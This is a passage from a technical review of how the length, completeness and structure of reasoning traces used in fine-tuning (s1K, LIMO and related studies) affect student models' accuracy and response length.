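Suppose a batch has one response of 100 tokens and one of 10,000, and the model predicts both equally well. The token average gives the long response 99% of the weight, because it supplies 10,000 of the 10,100 terms. The example average gives each response half the weight, so a token in the short response counts 100 times as much as a token in the long one.

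Common training code uses the token average. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, a documentation page for a widely used library, explains that the library's Trainer program divides the loss by the number of tokens to be predicted, even when it splits a batch into smaller pieces to fit in memory. But if a developer writes a custom loss function that doesn't use this number, Trainer divides by the number of pieces instead. When each piece holds one response and the function returns that response's mean loss, the result is the example average. Two runs on the same data can therefore weight long traces very differently without anyone intending it.

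Researchers who want long outputs tend to prefer averaging the training loss over tokens rather than over examples. *LongWriter* (2024), a project on generating texts of more than 10,000 words, reports that averaging over examples gave worse results on tasks with long outputs. *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data* (2024) averages over tokens for the same reason.

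The token average can also give long responses too much influence. *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026), the report on a model for text and images, notes that long samples dominate training under the token average, while the example average encourages short responses. As a compromise, it weights responses by the square root of their length, which would give the 10,000-token response 91% of the weight in the batch above. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) uses a similar rule and reports modest improvements on tests with long inputs, so long samples can apparently lose some of their weight without harm. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes two reinforcement learning runs that differ only in how they average the loss. The answers become concise in one run and rambling in the other. The effect is probably weaker in SFT, where the model imitates fixed responses.

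When a set mixes example lengths, the token average gives longer examples more weight. In s1K, number theory examples average about 5,300 tokens and biology examples about 2,900, based on the counts Muennighoff and colleagues give for each subject. A typical number theory example therefore has 1.8 times the weight of a typical biology example.

However, weighting can't explain why a set of uniformly long traces would beat a set of uniformly short ones. If every response in a batch becomes eight times as long, the loss averages over eight times as many terms but is no larger. Each update draws on more text, which should make it more reliable, but the model doesn't get any more updates. The extra tokens also add little if the model already predicts them well.

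### Do students copy the length of their training traces?

Models trained on longer traces usually write more, but their responses don't lengthen in proportion. Shen and colleagues compared a model trained on traces of about 1,500 tokens with one trained on traces of about 12,000. On MATH500, the model trained on longer traces wrote responses only about twice as long, averaging 4,716 tokens against 2,148 for correct answers and 15,695 against 8,247 for wrong ones.

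Combining these figures with each model's accuracy gives overall averages of about 2,900 tokens for the model trained on 1,500-token traces and 5,500 for the model trained on 12,000-token traces. The first model's responses were almost twice as long as its training examples, and the second model's were less than half as long as its own. Response length evidently depends on the test problem as well as on the training traces.

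The change is much larger when the traces differ in kind. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 mathematics examples, once with reasoning traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and once with ordinary step-by-step solutions from NuminaMath.

On AIME24, the model trained on reasoning traces averaged 15,902 tokens per response and scored 40.0%. The original model averaged 825 tokens and scored 16.7%, and the model trained on ordinary solutions averaged 687 tokens and scored 13.3%. The model trained on reasoning traces also wrote four times as much on AIME24 as on the easier MATH500, so it had not learned to write a fixed amount.

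When traces come from the same teacher and answer the same questions, training on longer ones barely lengthens the model's own reasoning. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues had QwQ-32B answer each s1K question ten times, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on either the shortest or the longest answer to each question. On three mathematics contests, the model trained on the longest answers averaged 18,094 thinking tokens, 8% more than the 16,706 averaged by the model trained on the shortest.

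The training sets probably differed by much more than that. When QwQ attempted each problem from the same contests 20 times, its longest attempts averaged more than twice as many tokens as its shortest. Accuracy was also similar, at 56.0% after training on the longest answers and 57.9% after training on the shortest. The student seems to learn the teacher's general way of working, and the length of a particular attempt matters little.

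### How much of the gain comes from writing more?

A longer response can raise a model's score by itself, because each token gives the model another step of computation and a place to record intermediate results. Capping response length is one way to find out how much of the gain depends on longer responses.

Muennighoff and colleagues trained a version of s1 with instructions about how long to think, then forced it to answer when it reached the limit. It scored 3.3% on AIME24 with 1,024 thinking tokens, 30.0% with 2,048, and 40.0% with a limit of 16,384. They measured 26.7% for the original model, which used about 825 tokens per problem in tests by Li and colleagues. At close to that length, the fine-tuned model solved one problem, while the original solved eight, or five according to Li and colleagues. The fine-tuned model needed about 2,000 thinking tokens to outperform the original.

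This test is harsh because it interrupts the model mid-solution. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) found that a cap also lowers accuracy for models not trained on long traces. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct began to lose correct answers when the cap was only about 100 tokens below the length it needed. s1 was more tolerant and could still reach some correct answers with a third of its usual output. Lower accuracy under a cap therefore shows that a model needs room to complete its solution, but not that all of its thinking is useful.

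*Concise-9B* (2026) similarly concludes that a larger token budget helps because it lets a long trace finish, and that length doesn't help in itself. The paper compares Qwen3.5-9B with a version that thinks more briefly. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the briefer version solved 27 more problems in a hard test set than the original, though the 95% interval runs from 1 to 53. At 32,000 tokens, the two models did equally well.

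A fairer comparison would use a model that is given its length limit in advance. *L1* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train a model to think for a requested length. When asked for short responses, the model clearly outperformed an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, at the same length. So at least some of what a reasoning model learns can help without extra tokens. This may not apply to s1, which had no reinforcement learning to teach it to use a small number of tokens well.

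Researchers have also given the original model more tokens, but extra computation isn't enough if the model can't use it well. Wu appended "Wait" twice to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's responses, which raised its AIME24 score from 13.3% to 15.6%, a gain of less than one problem. About 86% of its answers stayed the same after the first "Wait". Muennighoff and colleagues sampled up to 64 answers per problem from the same model and used majority voting, but this didn't match s1.

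Li and colleagues got better results when they used a perfect checker to pick out a correct answer. They tested several models on OlympiadBench, a set of difficult contest problems. A single response from a fine-tuned model was about as accurate as the best of 2 to 16 attempts by the same model before fine-tuning. The original Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct used about 1,275 tokens per attempt on this test, while the version trained on QwQ's traces used 8,616, so one long response takes about as many tokens as seven short ones.

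Long traces may teach a model to make several attempts within one response and to recognize which one works. Majority voting is a poor substitute for that recognition when correct answers are rare. This account would also explain why some models gain little from long traces. Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of the OlympiadBench problems even with eight attempts and a perfect checker, and fine-tuning it on long traces improved it only marginally.

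### What happens when traces lose their endings?

A trace also shows the model when to stop thinking and give its answer. Muennighoff and colleagues removed this information from 74% of s1K's examples when they cut off each example at 4,096 tokens. The table compares the resulting model with one trained on complete examples.

| Test | Accuracy, cut | Accuracy, complete | Thinking tokens, cut | Thinking tokens, complete |
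|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 20,721 | 6,984 |
| MATH500 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 5,324 | 3,268 |
| GPQA Diamond | 52.5 | 53.0 | 6,841 | 3,568 |

The model trained on the cut examples produced thinking on AIME24 that averaged five times the length of the longest text in its training set, so it was not simply imitating the length of that text. Muennighoff and colleagues explain that a model trained on complete examples gets more practice at moving from its thinking to an answer, which makes it more likely to make that move at any given point.

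A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that the model learns a fixed probability h of ending its thinking at each token, equal to the share of training tokens at which thinking ends. Then

average thinking length ≈ 1/h = training tokens / number of endings

The complete set has 1,000 points where thinking ends in 4.7 million tokens, or one every 4,700 tokens. If every cut example lost its ending, the cut set has about 260 endings in 3.0 to 4.1 million tokens, or one every 12,000 to 16,000. Based on this spacing, the model trained on cut examples should think for about three times as long, as it did on AIME24.

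The increase was smaller on the other two tests, at 63% on MATH500 and 92% on GPQA Diamond. The probability of stopping isn't actually fixed, because a model is more likely to stop once it has found an answer. On easier problems it often finds one within 4,096 tokens, and the cut set still contains some endings in that range.

The experiment also separates the effect of finishing from that of token volume. Truncating each trace to its first 4,096 tokens removed between 13% and 36% of the tokens, yet the AIME24 score fell by 20 points. In the s1K-1.1 and LIMO comparisons, halving the tokens was associated with a difference of only about five to eight points. On the other tests, the model trained on truncated traces solved five fewer MATH500 problems and one fewer GPQA Diamond question. The model seems to have learned nearly as much from the first 4,096 tokens of each trace as from the whole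 trace, at least for problems on which it could finish.

A model trained on complete traces can still fail to finish its own. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from Nous Research trained on traces of up to 16,000 tokens. On LiveCodeBench, 60% of the 14-billion-parameter model's responses reached the limit of 40,960 tokens before the model finished its reasoning.

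To fix this, the researchers inserted the end-of-thinking marker at 30,000 tokens in the model's own overlong traces. They then fine-tuned the model again on these traces and some of the original training data. In the traces, they applied the loss only to the tokens that end the thinking and the response, so the model learned when to stop without training on the traces' content.

After this second round, nearly every response finished, and accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose from 28.6% to 42.5%. On AIME24, 28% of responses had been unfinished, but completing them raised accuracy only from 55.0% to 55.4%, presumably because most of the added answers were wrong. Learning to stop helps a model that keeps generating text after it has found an answer, but it does little when the model is stuck on the problem.

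The model trained on s1K's cut examples may have had both problems. Forcing it to answer after a fixed number of tokens would show how many of the six AIME24 questions it lost were ones it could solve.

### Scrambled, corrupted and padded traces

Researchers can test whether the reasoning in a trace matters by damaging it while keeping its length about the same. Li and colleagues took 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and had a language model divide each one into steps, starting a new step at each backtrack, self-check or change of direction. They then shuffled the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other traces, but left the final written solution intact. The average below covers MATH500, AIME24, OlympiadBench and the easier AMC23 contest.

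| Training traces | Four-test average | MATH500 | AIME24 | Tokens per AIME24 response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.2 | 84.8 | 16.7 | 825 |
| Unchanged | 66.3 | 89.2 | 40.0 | 13,088 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | 81.8 | 23.3 | 18,054 |
| Two-thirds of steps replaced | 52.0 | 81.8 | 20.0 | 12,864 |
| All steps replaced | 44.5 | 77.0 | 10.0 | 5,304 |
| Two-thirds of steps deleted | 53.5 | 84.2 | 26.7 | 6,798 |
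| All steps deleted | 49.5 | 79.2 | 13.3 | 620 |

The paper reports an average of 56.7% for the original model, but the four scores average 54.2%. It also gives two different output lengths, 13,088 and 15,902 tokens, for the model trained on unchanged traces. Neither discrepancy affects the main pattern.

Deleting every step leaves only QwQ's short written solutions to the same problems. Training on these made the model worse than it was before fine-tuning. So the choice of problems and the use of QwQ as the teacher can't fully explain the benefit of the full traces.

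Replacing steps is a better test of whether length matters, because it keeps the number of examples and the token volume about the same. With two-thirds of the steps replaced, the fine-tuned model wrote about as much on AIME24 as the model trained on intact traces, but solved only half as many problems. Shuffling the steps made responses even longer, yet the model solved 37 fewer MATH500 problems than with intact traces. Long training text and long responses are not enough for good accuracy if the steps don't follow from one another.

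The models trained on damaged traces copied the style of reasoning without its substance. When the steps in the training traces were shuffled, more than 92% of responses began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. The models trained on replaced steps sometimes introduced a "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

Errors within steps did much less harm. The model averaged 63.1% across the four tests after training on traces with wrong final answers, and 64.2% when half of all digits in the traces were replaced with random ones. It averaged 63.0% when the traces had all keywords that signal reconsideration, such as "wait" and "but", removed. Content does matter once enough of it is corrupted, because the average fell to 2.7% when every digit was random.

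Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters far more than the content of its steps. Their results show that incoherent traces harm a model, but not how much of the benefit of a normal trace comes from its coherence. Several of the damaged sets left the model worse than before fine-tuning, so it must have learned bad habits from them as well as failing to learn good ones. Filler text would be a cleaner control because it adds length without faulty reasoning.

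Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, controlled for trace length in experiments on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on traces that demonstrated strategies such as backtracking and checking results, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. For the control, they replaced the reasoning with placeholder tokens of the same total length.

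Llama prepared with the real strategies matched or exceeded Qwen2.5-3B, which reached about 60% without preparation. When the strategies were replaced with placeholders, Llama scored about 30% to 35%, no better than without preparation. Traces that showed the right strategies but reached wrong answers worked as well as traces with correct answers.

These small models played only one game and were scored after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can strengthen backtracking and checking only if the model already does them sometimes, so it may exaggerate the difference between real traces and filler. Fine-tuning on a padded version of s1K, without reinforcement learning, would provide better evidence about small reasoning sets.

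Filler can also help. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) reviews research in which models reasoned better when given meaningless "pause" tokens, which allow extra computation before the answer.

More backtracking doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning. Hassid and colleagues counted words such as "but", "wait" and "hmm" in the traces of several reasoning models. For a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, traces on contest mathematics averaged 352 such words when the answer was wrong and 95 when it was right. Traces with wrong answers were also longer, but in almost all cases they still had more of these words than traces of similar length with right answers.

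Shen and colleagues found that in failed attempts, "but" and "wait" made up nearly 9% of the words from a model trained on 1,500-token traces and about 2% from one trained on 12,000-token traces. They suggest that longer traces teach a more consistent way of reasoning. The model trained on shorter traces may also have repeated these words because it was stuck. Either way, counting such words is a poor measure of how well a model checks its work, which is a problem for selection rules that rely on these counts, like the one used for the second version of LIMO.

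## When do shorter traces work as well or better?

Long traces contain a lot of checking, and if some of it teaches the student model very little, as may be the case, a developer could delete it without loss. Shortening the traces for a fixed set of problems also reduces token volume, while the number of examples stays the same. If accuracy falls, the cause could be either the shorter traces or the lower token volume, but if it doesn't, the deleted text wasn't needed to reach that accuracy.

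### Removing checks that barely affect the answer

*LIMOPro* describes a way to choose what to delete, which the researchers applied to s1K and to both versions of LIMO:

1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet divided each trace into steps of a few sentences.
2. The researchers labeled each step as forward reasoning, verification, a second method or error correction. They used key phrases such as "let me check" where they could and Claude's judgment elsewhere. Four graduate students reviewed 5% of the labels and all agreed with 93.4% of those.
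3. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored every step other than forward reasoning by how much harder the answer was to predict without it.
4. The researchers deleted the lowest-scoring steps, kept all of the forward reasoning, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the shortened traces.

The score in step 3 is

importance = log(perplexity of the answer without the step / perplexity with it)

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the score is the increase in that loss. If deleting a step raises the loss on the answer from 0.30 to 0.35, the step scores 0.05. The score is a rough guide to what a step teaches, because a check that finds no mistake will hardly change the probability of the answer but may still show a student how to check.

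The table compares models trained on the original and pruned traces. Tokens are the average length of the model's responses.

| Training set | | AIME24 | AMC23 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1K | Accuracy | 37.9 to 42.1 | 80.9 to 83.1 | 60.7 to 61.6 |
| | Tokens | 6,646 to 4,716 | 4,542 to 3,809 | 4,172 to 2,472 |
| LIMO, first version | Accuracy | 56.7 to 63.3 | 91.9 to 93.8 | 67.2 to 71.2 |
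| | Tokens | 12,497 to 10,588 | 5,516 to 5,235 | 7,173 to 6,969 |
| LIMO, second version | Accuracy | 66.3 to 71.2 | 94.4 to 96.6 | 70.2 to 74.2 |
| | Tokens | 13,896 to 12,163 | 6,843 to 6,348 | 8,035 to 6,968 |

Accuracy rose and responses became shorter in all nine comparisons, but the gains may be inflated. The researchers downloaded the models trained on the original data and trained the models on pruned data themselves, so the training runs differed as well as the data. They also seem to have used different amounts of pruning for different tests, since for s1K they list 4.31 million training tokens for AIME24 and AMC23 but 4.39 million for GPQA Diamond. If they picked whichever version scored best on each test, some of the improvement comes from that selection.

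The experiment's main weakness as evidence about length is that pruning removed only 3% to 9% of the tokens. In the s1K-1.1 and LIMO comparisons, AIME24 scores were five to eight points lower with half the tokens. At that rate, deleting 9% would lower the score by about one point, which is too little for this experiment to detect. The results are therefore compatible with token volume being important.

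These results are better evidence that a small amount of text can have a large effect on a model's behavior. Deleting 4% of s1K's tokens shortened responses on AIME24 by 29%. As a control, the researchers removed checking steps at random until s1K was the same size as the pruned set. This shortened responses about as much, but the AIME24 score was 36.7%, slightly below the score with the full s1K. Using scores to choose which steps to remove seems to have helped accuracy, although the five-point advantage over random removal amounts to fewer than two problems.

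For the first version of LIMO, AIME24 accuracy was highest with 20% to 30% of the checking steps deleted. It declined with heavier pruning, so at least some of the checking is useful.

### Cutting out the middle

In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) made larger cuts with a simpler rule. They treated each paragraph of a trace in s1K-1.1 as a step, kept the first 100 and last 100 steps, and deleted everything in between. This removed about 20% of the set's tokens, all from traces with more than 200 steps. The table gives average accuracy on AIME24, GPQA Diamond and MATH500.

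| Version of s1K-1.1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Complete traces | 73.5 | 63.9 |
| First 100 and last 100 steps | 75.2 | 64.5 |
| First 200 steps | 73.7 | 61.0 |
| Last 200 steps | 71.8 | 57.0 |
| 200 random steps | 70.9 | 58.2 |
| Claude's rewrite, about half the length | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Gemini's rewrite, about half the length | 49.6 | 44.1 |

Both models did at least as well when trained on the longest traces with the middle removed. The gains are small, and part of them may come from the researchers cutting off the complete traces at 20,000 tokens. Some complete traces would have lost their endings, while the shortened versions kept them.

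The 32-billion-parameter model did much worse when trained on the rewritten traces. It scored 64.4% on AIME24 after training on complete traces, 33.3% with Claude's rewrites and 17.8% with Gemini's. The shorter length is unlikely to be the reason. Half of an s1K-1.1 trace is about 5,000 tokens, roughly the length of an original s1K trace. Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same model on those original traces, and it scored 50.0%. Hwang and colleagues suspect that rewriting disrupted the wording and structure of the reasoning.

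Hwang and colleagues' results also cast doubt on *LIMOPro*'s rule of keeping all forward reasoning. They had language models label a sample of steps, and 54% of those from the deleted middle were deductions, while only 9% were verification and 14% backtracking. A student model can apparently still learn when deductions are missing, as long as the trace keeps its beginning and end. The researchers think the model fills the gaps from its own knowledge. That would fit their finding that, with s1K-1.1, only models that already did well on general-knowledge tests benefited from deleting the middle.

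Cutting reasoning off partway can work worse than removing it entirely, even when the traces are short. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports training models to carry out tasks on websites, using a teacher's reasoning in blocks that averaged about 1,000 characters. The student succeeded on 41.5% of tasks when trained with complete blocks, 33.6% with no reasoning, 31.0% with blocks cut off at 500 characters, and 26.8% with blocks cut off at 250. The researchers suggest that the student learned to stop reasoning mid-thought.

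A developer can avoid damaged traces by sampling several for each question and keeping the shortest. When Hassid and colleagues did this with QwQ-32B's answers to the s1K questions, the 32-billion-parameter student scored about one to three points higher on all four tests with the shortest traces than with the longest. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student, the average score on three mathematics contests was 18.0% with the shortest traces, 18.2% with random ones and 16.8% with the longest. This tests length more cleanly than pruning does, because the same teacher wrote every trace in full.

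### Small students and long traces

Most of the results for s1 and LIMO come from students with 32 billion parameters. Smaller students can do better with short solutions than with long traces. Li, Yue and colleagues (*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, 2025) fine-tuned ten models on problems from the 7,500-problem MATH training set, keeping only those that both teachers got right. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote the long traces, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote the short solutions. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

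| Student | Long traces | Short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 |

In both families, students with up to 3 billion parameters performed better when trained on short solutions, while those with at least 7 or 8 billion performed better when trained on long traces. Both sets had the same problems, so the extra tokens in the long traces did not help the smallest models.

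Size may matter partly because small models know less mathematics. The disadvantage of long traces was much smaller for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has extra mathematical training, than for the general model of the same size. The testing method may also have exaggerated the gap. Li, Yue and colleagues always took the model's most likely next token, and they describe one small student that kept repeating its thoughts and never stopped. Later researchers avoided this way of choosing tokens because it often makes reasoning models repeat themselves.

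In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether more examples would solve the problem. They fine-tuned nine models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 8,000 to 220,000 mathematics problems, each with one correct trace from R1, and averaged accuracy over AIME24, AMC23 and MATH500.

With 8,000 traces, accuracy fell noticeably in every model family. Gemma-3-1B dropped from 24% to about 6%, and even Qwen2.5-14B dropped from 50% to 45%. More traces helped every model, but not equally. Qwen2.5-14B was well above its original accuracy with 16,000 traces and reached 66% with 32,000. Qwen2.5-1.5B needed 32,000 to do slightly better than before fine-tuning. The smallest models never regained their original accuracy. With all 220,000 traces, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 11%, down from 14%, and Gemma-3-1B scored 15%, down from 24%.

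Surprisingly, 8,000 long traces made a 14-billion-parameter model worse, while about a thousand greatly improved the 32-billion-parameter models in s1 and LIMO. The training settings may partly explain this. Luo and colleagues used batches of 8 examples for the smallest set and 128 for the largest, with the same learning rate. All the runs had between 3,000 and 4,000 updates, but each update on the smallest set used far less text, so it was noisier. The runs on larger sets also processed more tokens in total, so we can't tell how much of the recovery came from new examples. More passes through the 8,000 traces might also have helped, as repetition did for Olmo3-7B.

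Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to accumulated errors. After Qwen was trained on 8,000 traces, the share of its responses containing reflection rose from below 5% to about 75%, and responses became much longer. A model that makes a mistake in 1% of its steps and never corrects one has a 74% chance of completing 30 steps without error but only a 16% chance of completing 180. Reflection is meant to catch such mistakes, but a weak student may learn to imitate the phrases used in checking before it learns to check its work.

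To test this, they gave the models 400 arithmetic problems of 5 to 15 operations, which require no choice of strategy. After training on 8,000 traces, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy dropped by 30% and its average response grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because worse arithmetic might also lengthen responses by adding attempts to correct errors.

The damage can also affect later training. Small models trained on 8,000 long traces before reinforcement learning stayed behind models trained on none, while those trained on 128,000 ended up ahead. Even Qwen2.5-0.5B ended up ahead after training on 128,000 traces, although they had initially made it worse.

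### Is an intermediate length best?

A small student model might learn most from traces that are longer than an ordinary solution but shorter than a reasoning model's. Li, Yue and colleagues mixed one long trace with every four short solutions. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 45.9% after training on the mixture, compared with 43.4% on short solutions alone and 40.3% on long traces alone. Its responses averaged 1,249 tokens with the mixture, 576 with short solutions and 3,385 with long traces. More than half of the mixture's lead over short solutions comes from solving three more of the 40 problems in AMC23, so the advantage is uncertain.

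Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MI-Distillation*, made teachers that write traces of intermediate length. They averaged the weights of a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, and an ordinary one, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct:

teacher = λ × ordinary model + (1 − λ) × reasoning model

As λ rises from 0 to 1, the teacher's traces gradually shorten. Two 3-billion-parameter students, one Qwen and one Llama, typically scored highest on MATH500 with a teacher at an intermediate λ. This supports an intermediate optimum more directly than the mixture does, because the mixture contains no traces of intermediate length. However, the teacher's accuracy and depth of reasoning also change with λ, so length may not be the reason.

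The best length also seems to depend on the student model. Lan and colleagues found that short solutions beat long traces for Qwen2.5 students of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, while long traces were slightly better at 7 billion.

Weaker evidence comes from on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own responses and learns from the teacher's predictions for each token. *Pass the Baton* (2026) compares limits of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens on the student's responses during training. Both students, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, did best at 4,096. But the smaller one averaged 30.4% over eight tests at that limit and 30.3% at 1,024, so its result is weak evidence that the longer limit is better. Both students were also versions of Qwen3 with thinking switched off, and may already have learned to reason at length.

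Researchers often find that a model's accuracy peaks at an intermediate response length, but these comparisons don't directly test the effect of training on shorter traces. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that R1's accuracy on MATH500 was 93.3% for fairly short to medium-length responses and 44.4% for the longest tenth. Many of the longest responses were presumably to the hardest problems. A newer model, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, had almost the same accuracy at every length.

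The best trace length also depends on what the model is for. *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral's report on a family of small models, describes adding long traces to the fine-tuning data for a chat model. A larger share of long traces raised the model's scores in science and mathematics, but also produced excessive reflection and backtracking that the developers didn't want in ordinary conversation.

### Shortening a model that already reasons

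Many papers on concise reasoning start with a model that has already learned to reason from long traces, then train it to write less. Their results show that the model can then reason well with fewer tokens, but not whether it could have learned to reason from short traces.

In *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models distilled from R1 on 800 samples for 50 updates. They had each model answer each question 16 times and kept the questions it always got right. They then paired the shortest and longest answers to each question and trained the model to make the shorter one more likely relative to the longer one. The 7-billion-parameter model's responses on MATH500 fell from 4,223 tokens to 2,033, and its accuracy fell from 92.2% to 91.4%.

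The model had already gained its ability from long traces, and the 800 samples changed only how it used that ability, so this result shouldn't count as another success for a small set of short examples. *LIMOPro* and the study by Hwang and colleagues provide more relevant evidence, because their main student model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, averaged fewer than 1,000 tokens per AIME24 problem before fine-tuning.

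Ordinary fine-tuning on short traces doesn't always shorten a model's responses much. Hong and colleagues found that it reduced response length on MATH500 by only about 9%. In *VERS* (2026), Qwen3-8B barely shortened its reasoning after training on its own shortest correct answers to 6,268 questions. *VERS* also produced shorter traces by editing the model's internal activations as it wrote. Training on these traces saved more tokens but lowered accuracy on hard questions.

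By contrast, *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) reports that student models trained on pruned solutions to grade-school word problems closely matched the length of those solutions. When the researchers kept 70% of each training trace, responses shrank from 189 tokens to 134, or about 70% of their original length. Pruning may be easier to imitate when the whole solution fits in a few lines.

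### A threshold, or no effect of length?

The successful cuts left traces that were still long, so long traces may be necessary. After pruning, examples average about 4,300 tokens in s1K, 5,700 in the first version of LIMO and 10,500 in the second. The s1K-1.1 traces average about 8,000 tokens without their middles. Even Hassid and colleagues' shortest traces were probably thousands of tokens long, since QwQ-32B averaged 8,400 on the third of contest problems that were easiest for it. A student model might need traces of a certain length but gain little from longer ones.

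Du and colleagues' results fit this view, because traces of about 2,400 tokens seemed too short and those beyond 4,000 added little. In Shen and colleagues' length series, scores were still higher at 12,000 tokens, but token volume had risen too. Alternatively, length may have no effect of its own. Short solutions may fail because they usually leave out checking and second attempts, and heavily cut traces may fail because they no longer make sense.

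Deciding between these views requires short traces that are complete, correct and still include checking. A teacher model trained to reason at a requested length, like the one in *L1*, could write traces of 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens for the same problems, using only problems it can solve at every length. A separate student model would then be trained on each set. If length has no effect, the five students should score about the same. If there is a threshold, scores should rise steeply with length at first and then level off. A steady rise up to 8,000 tokens would count against both views.

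A threshold could also be a minimum number of total tokens rather than a minimum trace length. Training on several short traces per problem, as in the fixed-budget design above, would show which one matters. The experiment should include students of about 3 and 32 billion parameters, since the best length may differ between them, and report results separately for easy and hard test problems. Short traces might teach a model to solve problems that need little work, but not to sustain the longer reasoning that harder ones require.

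## Is a thousand-example set still small when it is counted in tokens?

Small sets of long traces clearly improve large models, though the best trace length is still uncertain. Like Zhou et al. before them, Muennighoff et al. and Ye et al. infer that pretraining supplied the ability, because so little fine-tuning couldn't have taught such a difficult skill.

Describing s1K as "a thousand examples" arguably understates the training. Its responses total 4.7 million tokens, which is very roughly 3.5 million words, or 35 books of 100,000 words each. Gemini wrote them, and it was far better at competition mathematics than the student model. If a person improved at mathematics after studying 35 books of worked solutions by someone much better, we wouldn't normally conclude that they had already known the mathematics.

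### How small is it next to pretraining?

Defenders of the argument can reply that 4.7 million tokens is still tiny beside pretraining. Qwen's developers report pretraining Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, so

4.7 million / 18 trillion ≈ 0.00000026

or one token of s1K for every 3.8 million tokens of pretraining. Counting repeats doesn't change the picture much. The 133 million tokens processed in 15 epochs on LIMO come to one for every 135,000.

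Most pretraining text has nothing to do with mathematics, so the full 18 trillion tokens may be the wrong comparison. Even if only a thousandth of them were useful for competition problems, that would be 18 billion tokens, 3,800 times as many as in s1K. The real share may be much higher. Ye and colleagues put the mathematical reasoning data for Llama 3 at 3.7 trillion tokens, about twice their figure for all of Llama 2's training data.

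Counting tokens instead of examples therefore doesn't refute the claim that the training was small. The inference that a small amount of training can't teach anything new is weaker. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* includes a set of 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's knowledge cutoff. At a few dozen tokens each, they would total less than a thousandth of the tokens in s1K, yet a model that learned them in fine-tuning could not have got them from pretraining.

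Competition mathematics is a skill, but small sets may be able to teach skills as well as facts. Sheikh's model, for example, largely learned base-7 multiplication from fine-tuning. It may have combined things it already knew, such as ordinary multiplication and changing bases, but most people who learn a new skill do the same.

### Counting bits instead of tokens

Tokens are also an imperfect unit, because a model can already predict many of them. We can allow for this by measuring how surprising each response token is to the base model, meaning here the model as it was before the fine-tuning in question:

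information in a set = Σ −log₂ p(token | everything before it)

This is the usual SFT loss, summed over the set and measured in bits. A token adds 0.15 bits if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, 1 bit at 0.5, and 6.6 bits at 0.01. If two people have the same base model and the same questions, one can send the other all the responses using about the total number of bits, with a code that uses fewer bits for likelier tokens.

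Some sets contain far less information than their token counts suggest. *SoFT* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models predicted several kinds of training data before fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B already gave a probability above 0.9 to 87% of the tokens in one source, a set of computer terminal tasks. In every 1,000 tokens, those 870 together add at most about 130 bits of information, which is about what 20 tokens with a probability of 0.01 would add.

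That figure probably doesn't apply to s1K. The researchers had removed the teacher's reasoning from the terminal data, which left mostly commands and answers, and Qwen3-8B had already been through post-training, the training stages after pretraining. The token count of such data also depends heavily on what is counted. Across all their agentic data, in which a model acts through tools, the full text comes to 53.6 million tokens, but the model learns to produce only 7.3 million of them. The rest are instructions, tool outputs and other context.

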